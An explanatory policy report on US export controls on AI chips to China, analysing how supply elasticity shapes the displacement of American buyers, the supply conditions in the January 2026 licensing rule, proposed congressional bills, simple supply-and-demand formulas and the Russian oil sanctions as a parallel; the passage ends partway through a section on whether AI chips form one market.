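# Elastic and Inelastic Chip Supply in Models of AI Chip Export Controls

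## AI chips, export controls and the idea of supply elasticity

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and analysts have since tried to estimate how much computing power the restrictions deny Chinese companies and preserve for American ones. These estimates all depend on an assumption about supply. Supply is elastic if chipmakers can produce more whenever Washington allows sales to China, so that other customers lose nothing. If output is fixed, supply is inelastic, and each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers.

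### Who designs the chips, who makes them, and why totals matter

American companies design most advanced AI chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia, by far the largest, and its rival AMD sell chips to outside customers, while Google and Amazon mostly keep their own designs in their own data centres and rent out computing time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory into one chip, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The most widely used figures on this supply chain come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It put Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at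 63 percent in 2025, with virtually all of the rest reserved for other American designs. Chinese and American orders for Nvidia chips therefore go to the same few plants.

China also has chip designers, chiefly Huawei, but American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment limit their output. For 2026, the Institute for Progress assumed that China would produce the equivalent of 167,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 2.4 percent of the 6.89 million it assumed for American designers. At that ratio, China's total supply depends far more on what it can buy abroad than on what it makes at home, at least for now.

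National chip totals matter even though companies train the models, partly because a buyer who cannot get the best chip can connect more of a weaker one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued on these grounds that which chips China can buy matters far less than how many it can amass. The largest models already use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips. Training is only part of the demand. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, and serving customers also takes a great deal. A country with more chips can support more frontier companies, experiments and users.

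The total is still a rough measure. It leaves out how a country divides its chips among firms, and it is misleading when companies rent chips. Chinese firms use American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a count of chips shipped to China misses them. The distinction between a stock and a year's additions also matters. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2025 that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity, which is a ratio of stocks. Its export model instead calculates the compute advantage, which is new American computing power in a year divided by new Chinese computing power in that year. The compute advantage can be many times larger or smaller than the ratio of stocks.

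### The chips, and a common unit for them

Nvidia names its chip generations after scientists. Hopper chips first came out in 2022, Blackwell followed, and Vera Rubin is the generation after that. The company has also designed weaker versions for China within a generation.

| Chip | What it is | Processing performance (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Cut-down Hopper chip for the Chinese market | about 0.04 |
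| H200 | Best Hopper chip, released in 2024 | about 0.26 |
| B30A | Proposed half-size Blackwell chip for China | 0.5 |
| B200 | Earlier full-size Blackwell chip | about 0.67 |
| B300 | Flagship Blackwell chip | 1 |
| Vera Rubin | Next generation, expected in late 2026 | above 1 |

The ratios are based on total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the American rules. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The Institute for Progress put the B30A at 30,000, half the B300's score, and the older H100 at 15,800. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and better memory, so it gets the same score. The B200's score of 40,000 is inferred from the Institute's average of 42,667 for the B100, B200 and B300, with the B100 at 28,000.

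The number of B300-equivalents in a quantity of chips is the number of B300s that would have the same processing performance. One million H200s are roughly 263,000 B300-equivalents. The published models use this unit, which lets analysts add up different types of chips.

Comparing chips by TPP has a weakness, which the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) discusses at some length. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hopper chips cannot go below 8 bits. An H200 does about 0.4 times as much work as a B300 if both use 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 0.13 times as much if the B300 uses 4-bit arithmetic for everything. The TPP ratio of 0.26 falls between the two, and which ratio is right depends on what the buyer is running. In late 2025 most training still seemed to use 8 bits or more. None of these ratios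 counts memory speed, which usually limits a chip that is answering users' queries. The H200 provides about as much memory speed per dollar as the B300.

### American rules on sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the first broad rule in October 2022, covering Nvidia's best chips at the time, the A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell outside the rule because they had slower connections between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by judging chips on total processing performance and performance density (performance relative to the size of the silicon). Nvidia then announced the H20, which has far less processing power than an H100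 but fast memory.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence for it. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the halt lasted about three months. In August the Bureau approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Within weeks, Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the chip. Since then a legal sale has in practice needed permission from both governments.

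In November 2025 the administration refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip that would have delivered half the performance of a B300 for about half the price. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is from an older generation but has about six times the processing power of the H20. Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, said the decision effectively ended a policy of keeping as large a lead as possible.

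The decision became law on 15 January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the Bureau had reviewed applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless there was an exceptional reason to approve. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,800, but the B30A, at 30,000, and all full-size Blackwell chips do not. Applicants must also certify, among other things, that the sales will not take supply away from American customers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the government can collect its 25 percent as a tariff because the chips have to pass through a testing laboratory in the United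 States on their way from Taiwan.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals with renting computing power. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, while the public can still comment on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule slightly inaccurately, as new limits on exports to data centres in embargoed countries. The licence requirement applies to data centres "wherever located" that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in those countries, including China.

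The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount of computing power at 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres. That is 200 B300s or about 760 H200s, far fewer chips than the clusters that train frontier models contain. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be smuggled into China, though American-owned companies there can be exempt. The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that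 was never enforced.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia still may not sell Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers. The H200 and weaker chips can go to China under a licence, but Nvidia is no longer shipping Hopper chips there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Large-scale renting by Chinese companies also needs a licence, which the Bureau decides case by case. Comments on the November rule are open until 19 January 2027. Some of these rules may change. Senate bills would tighten the controls, and one would let Congress review licences (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Trump said in November that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, once something better has replaced them (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026).

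### Supply elasticity

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises over a stated period when price rises by one percent. Real industries fall between an elasticity of zero, where no price increase leads producers to make more chips in that period, and an infinite elasticity, where producers will fill any order at the current price.

A footnote by the Institute for Progress gives an example that can illustrate most of the argument. In it, chipmakers produce eight chips. American customers get six, customers in partner countries get two, and China buys none. Washington then allows sales to China, which buys four.

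With perfectly elastic supply, chipmakers produce twelve, and everyone else still has eight. With perfectly inelastic supply they still produce eight. Four are left for the others, and if these split them three to one as before, American customers get three and partners get one. (The footnote gives the partners two, but then there would be nine chips.)

In an intermediate case, the new demand raises the price from $40,000 to $50,000 and output from eight chips to ten. Both rise by 25 percent, so the elasticity is 1. China buys four chips, leaving six for other buyers, two fewer than before. The displacement rate is the number of chips other buyers lose for each chip sold to China, here two divided by four, or 0.5. It is 0 when supply is fully elastic and 1 when supply is fully inelastic. Supply elasticity describes only how producers respond to price, while the displacement rate also depends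 on how readily other buyers give up chips when the price rises.

Fast growth in chip output does not show that supply is elastic. The Institute for Progress estimated that American designers would go from 3.67 million B300-equivalents in 2025 to 6.89 million in 2026, a rise of 88 percent. But that forecast covers output that chipmakers had planned before any decision to let China buy, and TSMC and the memory makers were adding capacity anyway. Economists call this a shift of the supply curve, meaning that the industry can now make more at any given price than it could a year ago. Elasticity concerns movement along the curve, which here means the extra output that chipmakers would produce in response to a new buyer's bids.

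Suppose planned production in the example grows by the same 88 percent, from eight chips this year to fifteen next year, and China buys four of next year's chips. If output cannot exceed the plan, the other customers get eleven. That is four fewer than they would have had without the Chinese order, so the displacement rate is still 1, even though they get three more than this year and nobody looks worse off. Displacement has to be measured against what would have happened without the order, which nobody can observe. This is a large part of why the question is hard to settle with data.

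Growth and elasticity are harder to tell apart over longer periods. Chipmakers build plants because they expect customers, and they might have built more if they had expected China to be a steady customer for years. Supply that hardly responds within a quarter may respond a good deal over three years. The definition of elasticity therefore needs a stated period, and calling chip supply elastic or inelastic without one conveys very little.

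When the United States blocks a Chinese order, the effect on other buyers depends on whether chip supply is elastic. In the example, China goes without four chips either way. If supply is elastic, those chips are never made, and American customers get the same six chips they would have had if the sale had been allowed. If supply is inelastic, the four chips go to other buyers, and American customers get six chips instead of three. Allowing the sale would give the United States 1.5 times as many new chips as China under elastic supply but only 0.75 times as many under inelastic supply, excluding the chips China makes for itself.

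## Two meanings of diversion: smuggled chips and chips taken from other buyers

American officials and analysts use "diversion" to mean two things. One is smuggling, moving controlled chips into China in breach of export law. The other is supply diversion, in which chips or manufacturing capacity go to Chinese orders instead of American customers. Tang and Tran use the word both ways in a single memo, for foundry capacity that American users lose and for chips that leak through grey markets.

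Suppose a trading company in Malaysia buys 1,000 B300s and ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. This is smuggling, whether or not other buyers lose chips. If chipmakers produced 1,000 extra chips to fill the order, no American customer lost any, so there was no supply diversion. Now suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to a Shenzhen company under a licence, and makes them with memory it would otherwise have put into chips for a data centre in Texas. This is legal, but it diverts supply from the Texas customer.

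Both kinds of diversion can happen at once. Smuggled chips come from the same factories as licensed ones, so when output is fixed, each smuggled chip leaves one fewer for other buyers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but that estimate alone doesn't show whether any American buyer got fewer chips as a result.

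Supply diversion is also narrower than displacement, because it leaves out buyers in other countries. In the eight-chip example with fixed output, the displacement rate is 1, but Americans lose 0.75 chips for each chip sold to China. American law on supply diversion deals only with the chips Americans lose.

### The supply conditions in the January 2026 rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its restrictions on H200 sales in January 2026, it made supply diversion a ground for refusing a licence. Exporters who want case-by-case review must certify that their sales meet two supply conditions, and must provide supporting data. The Bureau presumes denial if an application lacks this certification.

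The exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if this would cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This delay condition covers US orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so delaying a Blackwell order would violate it just as delaying an H200 order would.

The capacity condition concerns foundries, factories such as TSMC's that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundry capacity that "would otherwise be used" to make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States must not go to the Chinese order. This protects other companies' customers too. If H200s for China pushed Google's chips back in TSMC's queue, Nvidia would breach the condition even if none of its own customers had to wait. But Nvidia cannot see Google's place in the queue, so its certificate would be partly a guess.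 The condition also may not cover memory, since SK Hynix and Micron make chips of their own design and are not foundries in the usual sense.

Under a separate condition, the total processing performance of each chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped for use in the United States, counted from the model's first American shipment to the date of the application. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how many chips this allows in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that about half were H200s and that 75 percent of those went to the United States, which gives a cap of about 787,500 H200s. Allowing for undercounted sales, it put the limit for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X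 together at no more than about one million.

The cap does not measure supply diversion. Nvidia could stay under it even if every H200 made for China left an American customer without a better chip, and could reach it even if no American wanted another H200. Because the cap depends on past American sales, it is high for a chip that Americans once bought in large numbers but no longer want, and would be zero for a chip designed only for China and never sold in the US.

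### Inventory diversion and capacity diversion

The rule contains no method for deciding whether an export meets the supply conditions. IFP proposed one that distinguishes chips already made from chips not yet made. Inventory diversion happens when a Chinese order uses up stock that an American customer would have bought. Capacity diversion happens when production for China uses capacity that would have made comparable or better chips for American customers.

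Capacity diversion requires that Chinese and American orders need the same input, that the input is scarce, and that an American buyer is next in line for it. For example, an H200 contains six stacks of HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's B200 contains eight stacks of the same part. If Nvidia cannot get more stacks, making 100,000 H200s for China uses the memory needed for 75,000 B200s. Together, those B200s would have had about 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s in 8-bit arithmetic. Other buyers therefore lose more computing power than China gains, even though they lose fewer chips.

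Chips can also compete when their parts differ but are made with the same equipment. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips use a newer generation of memory than the H200, but SK Hynix and Micron make the memory layers for both generations with the same process. IFP expects this kind of competition to take longer to affect American buyers, because the memory makers must first change what they produce.

Having plenty of one input does not allow more chips to be made if another is scarce. The American contractor Amkor reportedly does most of the packaging of H200s for China, which shortens TSMC's packaging queue but does not increase the supply of memory or processors. IFP judged, mostly from manufacturers' statements, that all the main inputs were scarce in 2026.

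It is hardest to establish who would have received the input if China had not. IFP's evidence is that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and that Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Vera Rubins in March 2026, while it was waiting for Beijing to approve imports. This makes it very likely that a large Chinese order would leave American users with fewer chips, but it doesn't show that they would bear the whole loss. If they would have received 75 percent of the lost B200s, a Chinese order for 100,000 H200s would leave them with about 56,000 fewer B200s and buyers elsewhere with about 19,000 fewer.

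IFP found strong evidence that new H200 production would cause capacity diversion, but only weak evidence that selling existing stock would cause inventory diversion.

### Four hard cases

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. A higher price could not increase the number of chips already made, so their supply was completely inelastic. But selling them to China would take nothing from American customers if no American customer wanted them, because fixed supply causes displacement only when buyers compete for it. This exception does not cover new chips made to replace the stock. IFP would apply the capacity test to the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026, when inputs were already scarce.

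Diversion is harder to identify when the Chinese price is lower. Chinese customers reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each when American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000, though some large buyers could reportedly pay as little as $17,000. A small American cloud company might buy at $27,000 but not at $30,000. IFP counts an export as diversion if even one American buyer would take the chip at the Chinese price but cannot get it on those terms. That seems too broad, because whether the company loses a chip depends on what Nvidia would have done without the Chinese order. The export deprived the company of a chip if Nvidia would otherwise have cut its American price to clear the stock, but not if Nvidia would have left the chips in the warehouse, however unfair the pricing. The delay condition may not cover this case at all, because the company never placed an order that could be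 delayed.

TSMC also makes processors for phones, and making H200s for China could use capacity that would otherwise go to Apple or Qualcomm. The January rule protects advanced chips of every kind, so this would count as supply diversion if the phones were for American users. But American AI companies would have as many chips as before, so the effect on the compute advantage would be the same as with elastic supply.

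Suppose Microsoft loses chips meant for a data centre in Malaysia. An American company has lost computing power, but the rule protects only chips for end use in the United States. IFP thinks chips abroad may still qualify if they serve American users over the internet.

### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress have proposed two stricter tests. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it in November, would have given American buyers a right of first refusal. Before applying for a licence, a seller would have had to offer the chips publicly to Americans for at least 15 business days. Any Americans who asked to buy would then have had preference if they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

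The seller would also have had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American requests for the same chips, or for comparable ones made with similar processes or supplies;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for Americans, within 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The pricing clause would have helped the small cloud company. The House version, introduced by Representative John Moolenaar as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would even have let the company buy the chips on the terms offered to the Chinese customer. Both versions protect "United States persons" wherever they install their chips, so they would have covered Microsoft's Malaysian data centre. They largely exclude phone chips, because they cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

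The backlog test does more than prevent supply diversion. If Blackwells counted as comparable chips, a queue of Americans waiting for them could have stopped Nvidia from selling old H200s that no American wanted. But a backlog includes only requests that the seller cannot meet within standard lead times, so a year-long queue would no longer count if a year's wait became standard.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued against it, partly on the grounds that it would damage the world market for American chips. Congress did not enact it that year, and it is not among the three chip measures in the current defence bill.

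Representative Brian Mast introduced one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Under the bill, the Commerce Department, not the seller, would certify that an export did no harm to American supply. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution, which the president could veto. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, compares this to the way Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976.

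The original text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have required the department to certify that there was enough high-bandwidth memory, and enough of every other major component, to meet "the entirety of the demand" of United States persons. No licence could meet that standard during a shortage, even one for chips already in a warehouse. Mast's June 2026 version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), replaced this requirement with a certification that the licence would not reduce the availability of chips and components for Americans. This is much closer to a test for displacement because it concerns the effect of one export rather than the state of the whole market.

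Both versions also require a certificate that the export will not harm the American advantage in total installed processing power. Elastic supply would not help an exporter meet this requirement. Even if chipmakers produced every chip sold to China on top of planned production, and American buyers lost none, China's total would rise and the advantage would shrink. Read literally, the requirement would rule out any sale that adds to Chinese computing power.

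A Senate companion bill followed on 30 April 2026 (AIP, *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026*, 2026). In July, lawmakers moved to put it and two other export control measures into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott gave the package the last approval it needed from lawmakers on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

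A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months, whereas the June version set no end date. To counter smuggling, it would also require companies to track their chips. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the package gained momentum partly because of doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law.

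### What the tests assume about elasticity

Applying the capacity condition requires an assumption about how elastic supply is, though none of these texts mentions elasticity. If supply were fully elastic, every export would meet the condition, but if output is fixed and American users are next in line, no order for newly made chips can meet it.

Intermediate cases also fail the capacity condition if officials apply it strictly. In the earlier example, where the price rose from $40,000 to $50,000, two of China's four chips came from extra production and two from other buyers. The order fails if American users lose even one chip, regardless of the extra production. That loss might not violate the delay condition, because at $50,000 some customers order fewer chips and nobody's order is late.

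An official who finds that newly made H200s meet the capacity condition therefore assumes either that extra output will cover the whole order or that the chips would otherwise have gone to users outside the United States. Whether an order takes chips from Americans may also depend on the period considered. Under the GAIN AI Act, that period is the next 12 months, and the delay condition refers to normal lead times, but the capacity condition has no stated period. If chipmakers need two years to expand, an order might take chips from Americans this year, while a similar order placed well in advance for delivery in the third year might take none.

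The burden of proof also matters because an exporter knows little about capacity beyond its own orders. IFP suggested that the Bureau ask TSMC and the memory makers how full their production lines are, and whether other American customers would take any capacity freed by refusing a licence. It also suggested that the Bureau consider treating missing information as a reason to refuse. In practice, that would mean assuming inelastic supply whenever the evidence was incomplete. If the Bureau instead accepted exporters' certificates without checking them, it would in effect be assuming that supply is elastic.

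## How blocking one buyer changes price, output and everyone's purchases

When supply is neither fully elastic nor fully inelastic, some of the chips China buys are extra output and the rest would otherwise have gone to other customers. The split depends on how far the price rises and how much producers and other customers respond to it. A supply-and-demand model with only two buyers, China and everyone else, is enough to calculate the split.

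Economists do not seem to have published a formal model of AI chip controls that includes a limit on manufacturing capacity. The two formulas below were derived for this report from textbook economics, so they are only as reliable as their derivations. Both assume that AI chips are a single good, sold at one world price to anyone who will pay it. This describes Nvidia's sales poorly, but starting with the simple case makes it easier to see how Nvidia's actual practices change the results.

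### A licence that fixes China's purchases

Suppose the United States licenses X chips for China, and China would buy more than X if it could. The price settles where output equals X plus whatever everyone else wants at that price. What happens when X goes up depends on:

- ε, the elasticity of supply;
- η, the elasticity of the other buyers' demand, meaning the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent;
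- u, the other buyers' share of all chips sold.

Say that a slightly larger licence raises the price by g percent. Output then rises by εg percent. The other buyers cut their purchases by ηg percent, which is ηug percent of all chips sold, because they buy only a share u of them. China's additional chips can come only from these two sources, so they amount to (ε + ηu)g percent of sales. Dividing the other buyers' loss by this total gives

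displacement rate = ηu / (ε + ηu)

The remainder, ε / (ε + ηu), is new production. In the earlier example, the price rose from $40,000 to $50,000, and ε, η and u were all 1. With those values, the formula gives the same displacement rate as before, 0.5.

The next table assumes that the other buyers have 90 percent of the market.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Displacement rate if η = 0.5 | If η = 1 | If η = 2 |
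|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Unless output is completely fixed, the displacement rate depends on the size of ε relative to η. If both elasticities are 0.1, the rate is 0.47, the same as when both are 1. But the price rises much more when both are 0.1, because buyers who barely react to price keep bidding it up until chipmakers make more. A licence for one percent of world sales then raises the price by about 5 percent instead of about 0.5 percent.

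Some American AI companies may be in this position. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes Elon Musk as saying that his company xAI will take as many chips as its suppliers will provide. This shows that xAI wants more chips at today's prices, but not how many it would buy if prices rose by 50%. There don't seem to be good public estimates of η for AI chips.

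China gets X chips in every row of the table because supply elasticity doesn't affect Chinese purchases as long as the licence limit binds. It does affect how many chips other buyers lose, and therefore their compute advantage over China. Suppose chipmakers plan to make 1,000 chips, and China may buy 100. The other buyers get 1,000 chips if supply is fully elastic and 900 if it is fully inelastic, so their advantage is 10 to 1 or 9 to 1, a small difference. If China may buy 500, their advantage is 2 to 1 with fully elastic supply, but with fully inelastic supply each side gets 500 chips and the others have no lead. The supply assumption therefore matters more when the licence is larger.

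The limit also has to be the one that binds. According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, about twice as many as the January rule would allow. The American cap would therefore have bound if China had let them buy freely, but it did not. *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that Chinese customs officials said that month that H200s were not allowed into the country, and that Beijing later let only a handful of firms import some. The model works the same whichever government sets X, but while Beijing's limit is the lower one, raising the American cap changes neither the price nor anyone's purchases.

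### A restriction that makes chips dearer for China

Under many restrictions, Chinese companies can still get chips through smugglers or intermediaries, but they pay more than the world price. Suppose this extra cost, called a price wedge, is t percent, where t is small, and Chinese demand has the same elasticity η as everyone else's.

If the world price stayed where it was, Chinese purchases would fall by ηt percent. But when China buys less, the world price falls too, say by f percent. Chinese buyers then pay only t − f percent more than before. They cut their purchases by η(t − f) percent, the other buyers increase theirs by ηf percent, and chipmakers reduce output by εf percent. China's share of sales is 1 − u, so purchases match output when

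η(1 − u)(t − f) − ηuf = εf

This gives f = η(1 − u)t / (ε + η). Putting that back into η(t − f) shows that Chinese purchases fall by less than ηt percent. The actual fall is ηt multiplied by

(ε + ηu) / (ε + η)

With fixed supply, the factor is u, which is 0.90 if China has 10 percent of the market and 0.55 if it has 45 percent. With fully elastic supply, the factor is 1 in both cases. In an intermediate case, with ε and η both 1, it is 0.95 and 0.78 respectively.

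Suppose output is fixed at 100 chips, China initially buys 45, η is 1 and the wedge is 10 percent. When Chinese buyers cut back, the world price falls by 4.5 percent, which is enough for all 100 chips to sell. Chinese buyers therefore pay about 5.5 percent more than before, rather than 10 percent, and buy about 2.5 fewer chips, which go to other buyers. If supply were fully elastic, the world price would not change, China would buy 4.5 fewer chips, and chipmakers would produce 4.5 fewer.

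If China had been buying only 10 of the 100 chips, it would buy 0.9 fewer with fixed supply and 1 fewer with elastic supply, a small difference. An analyst who wrongly assumed elastic supply would overstate the fall in Chinese purchases by 11 percent in this case, but by 82 percent if China's share were 45 percent. Before the controls, China's share of Nvidia's sales was nearer 10 percent than 45 percent. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, put it at more than 20 percent in 2022. With a share of 20 percent, the overstatement would be 25 percent.

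Chinese demand may well be more elastic than American demand, because Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei. If so, a given wedge reduces their purchases of American chips more but also lowers the world price more, which widens the gap between the fixed-supply and elastic-supply results.

The formula extends a standard result about taxes. Stantcheva (2022), in *Tax Incidence and Efficiency Costs of Taxation*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, derives how buyers and sellers share a small tax when there is one group of buyers. Setting u to zero in the formula above gives her expression for the buyers' share, ε / (ε + η). The less elastic side bears more of the tax. When supply is fixed, sellers bear all of it, and buyers pay the same price and buy the same quantity as before. A small wedge would therefore not reduce China's purchases from a fixed output of chips unless other buyers also wanted them.

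In this textbook model, a charge on sales also has the same effect whether the buyer or the seller pays it. The American government's 25 percent of H200 revenue is therefore a wedge between the price Chinese customers pay and the amount Nvidia keeps, whoever nominally pays. To keep as much per chip as on an equivalent sale elsewhere, Nvidia would have to charge Chinese customers a third more. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, describes this as possible because Chinese demand would compete with that of existing customers and let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the charge or more.

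The reported prices don't fit this very well. Chinese orders were priced at about $27,000, below American online prices, and if that figure includes the government's cut, Nvidia would keep only about $20,000. Such a gap would be strange in a market with one world price, but less so for old stock that few Americans were buying.

The factor of 0.55 applies only to small wedges. Suppose a restriction doubles the price China pays relative to everyone else, and demand elasticity stays at 1 at every price. China's purchases fall from 45 chips to 29 if total output is fixed at 100, and to 22.5 if supply is elastic. The first fall is 0.71 times the second, and this ratio approaches 1 as the wedge grows, because at a high enough price nobody in China buys chips, whether supply is fixed or elastic. An effective ban likewise caps China's purchases at zero. Supply elasticity makes the most difference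 to Chinese purchases when a restriction is costly to get around but many buyers get around it anyway.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission estimated the size of such a wedge from trade data in *Throwing sand in the chips*. They compared American exports of controlled products to China with exports to other countries and of other products, from 2017 to 2024. In their main estimate, chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, though the result was only weakly significant. They judged this equivalent to an export tax of roughly 4 to 7 percent.

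A fall in the world price encourages purchases in China and everywhere else alike, so a comparison between destinations cancels out its effect. In the two-buyer model, such a comparison measures how far Chinese purchases would have fallen at a fixed world price, rather than how far they actually fell. If output had been fixed and China had been buying a fifth of it, a relative fall of 21 percent would mean an actual fall of about 18 percent. The trade categories also mix AI chips with many others, so 4 to 7 percent is not an estimate of the wedge on a smuggled Nvidia chip. Later evidence on smuggling prices measures that wedge more directly.

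### Russian oil after 2022

The sanctions on Russian oil are the closest recent parallel to the chip controls, although in that case many buyers refused one seller's goods, whereas under the chip controls a seller's government refuses a buyer. Western governments faced a similar choice between limiting the quantity Russia exported and forcing it to sell at a discount. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro, 2022) models how each option affects world supply and the world price.

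Russia's oil exports after the invasion of Ukraine look a lot like inelastic supply. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, found that the volume of Russian crude exports did not fall in the year after the invasion, and by their calculations it rose. Tankers that used to go to Europe went to India and China. But by March 2023 Russia was accepting a discount of $32 a barrel on its main export crude, compared with January 2022. Nearly half of that discount came from the cost of shipping oil over longer distances, which is a price wedge. Russia bore that cost, as the seller does in Stantcheva's fixed-supply case.

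A competitive model can't explain the other $17. Kilian and colleagues attribute it to the bargaining power of India and China, which could push the price down because they were the only buyers large enough to take so much oil once Europe stopped buying. The model therefore predicts the quantities correctly but accounts for less than half of the price change.

The parallel with Russia makes it more believable that chips blocked from one buyer will go to another when producers keep producing. It is a worse guide to prices, because Russia had to find new customers and pay them to switch, whereas demand for Nvidia's chips in 2026 already exceeds supply.

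The oil example also shows that a wedge changes over time. Russia built up a "shadow fleet" of tankers that used no Western services and could carry oil sold above the G7 price cap. *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) models the growth of this fleet and finds, surprisingly, that a tighter cap and tighter enforcement would hurt Russia less. Stricter rules reduce the volume Russia can sell at the capped price, which raises the world price and therefore the profit on all the oil the shadow fleet carries.

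New sanctions can widen a wedge again. After the United States acted against the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, the discount offered to Indian refiners rose from $3 to $7 a barrel within a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Desperate for buyers, Russia throws India its biggest oil discounts yet* (2025). (That discount is on delivered oil, so it is not comparable with the $32.) Chip smugglers can likewise invest in better routes, which a formula with a constant t leaves out.

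### Are AI chips one good?

CSIS argues that Chinese and American customers do not compete for the same chips, because the H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin have separate supply chains. According to its commentary, TSMC makes their processors with different manufacturing processes, and the chips use different packaging and different generations of memory. If so, they are separate goods, and extra H200s for China would not reduce the supply of Vera Rubins, even if the supply of each were inelastic.

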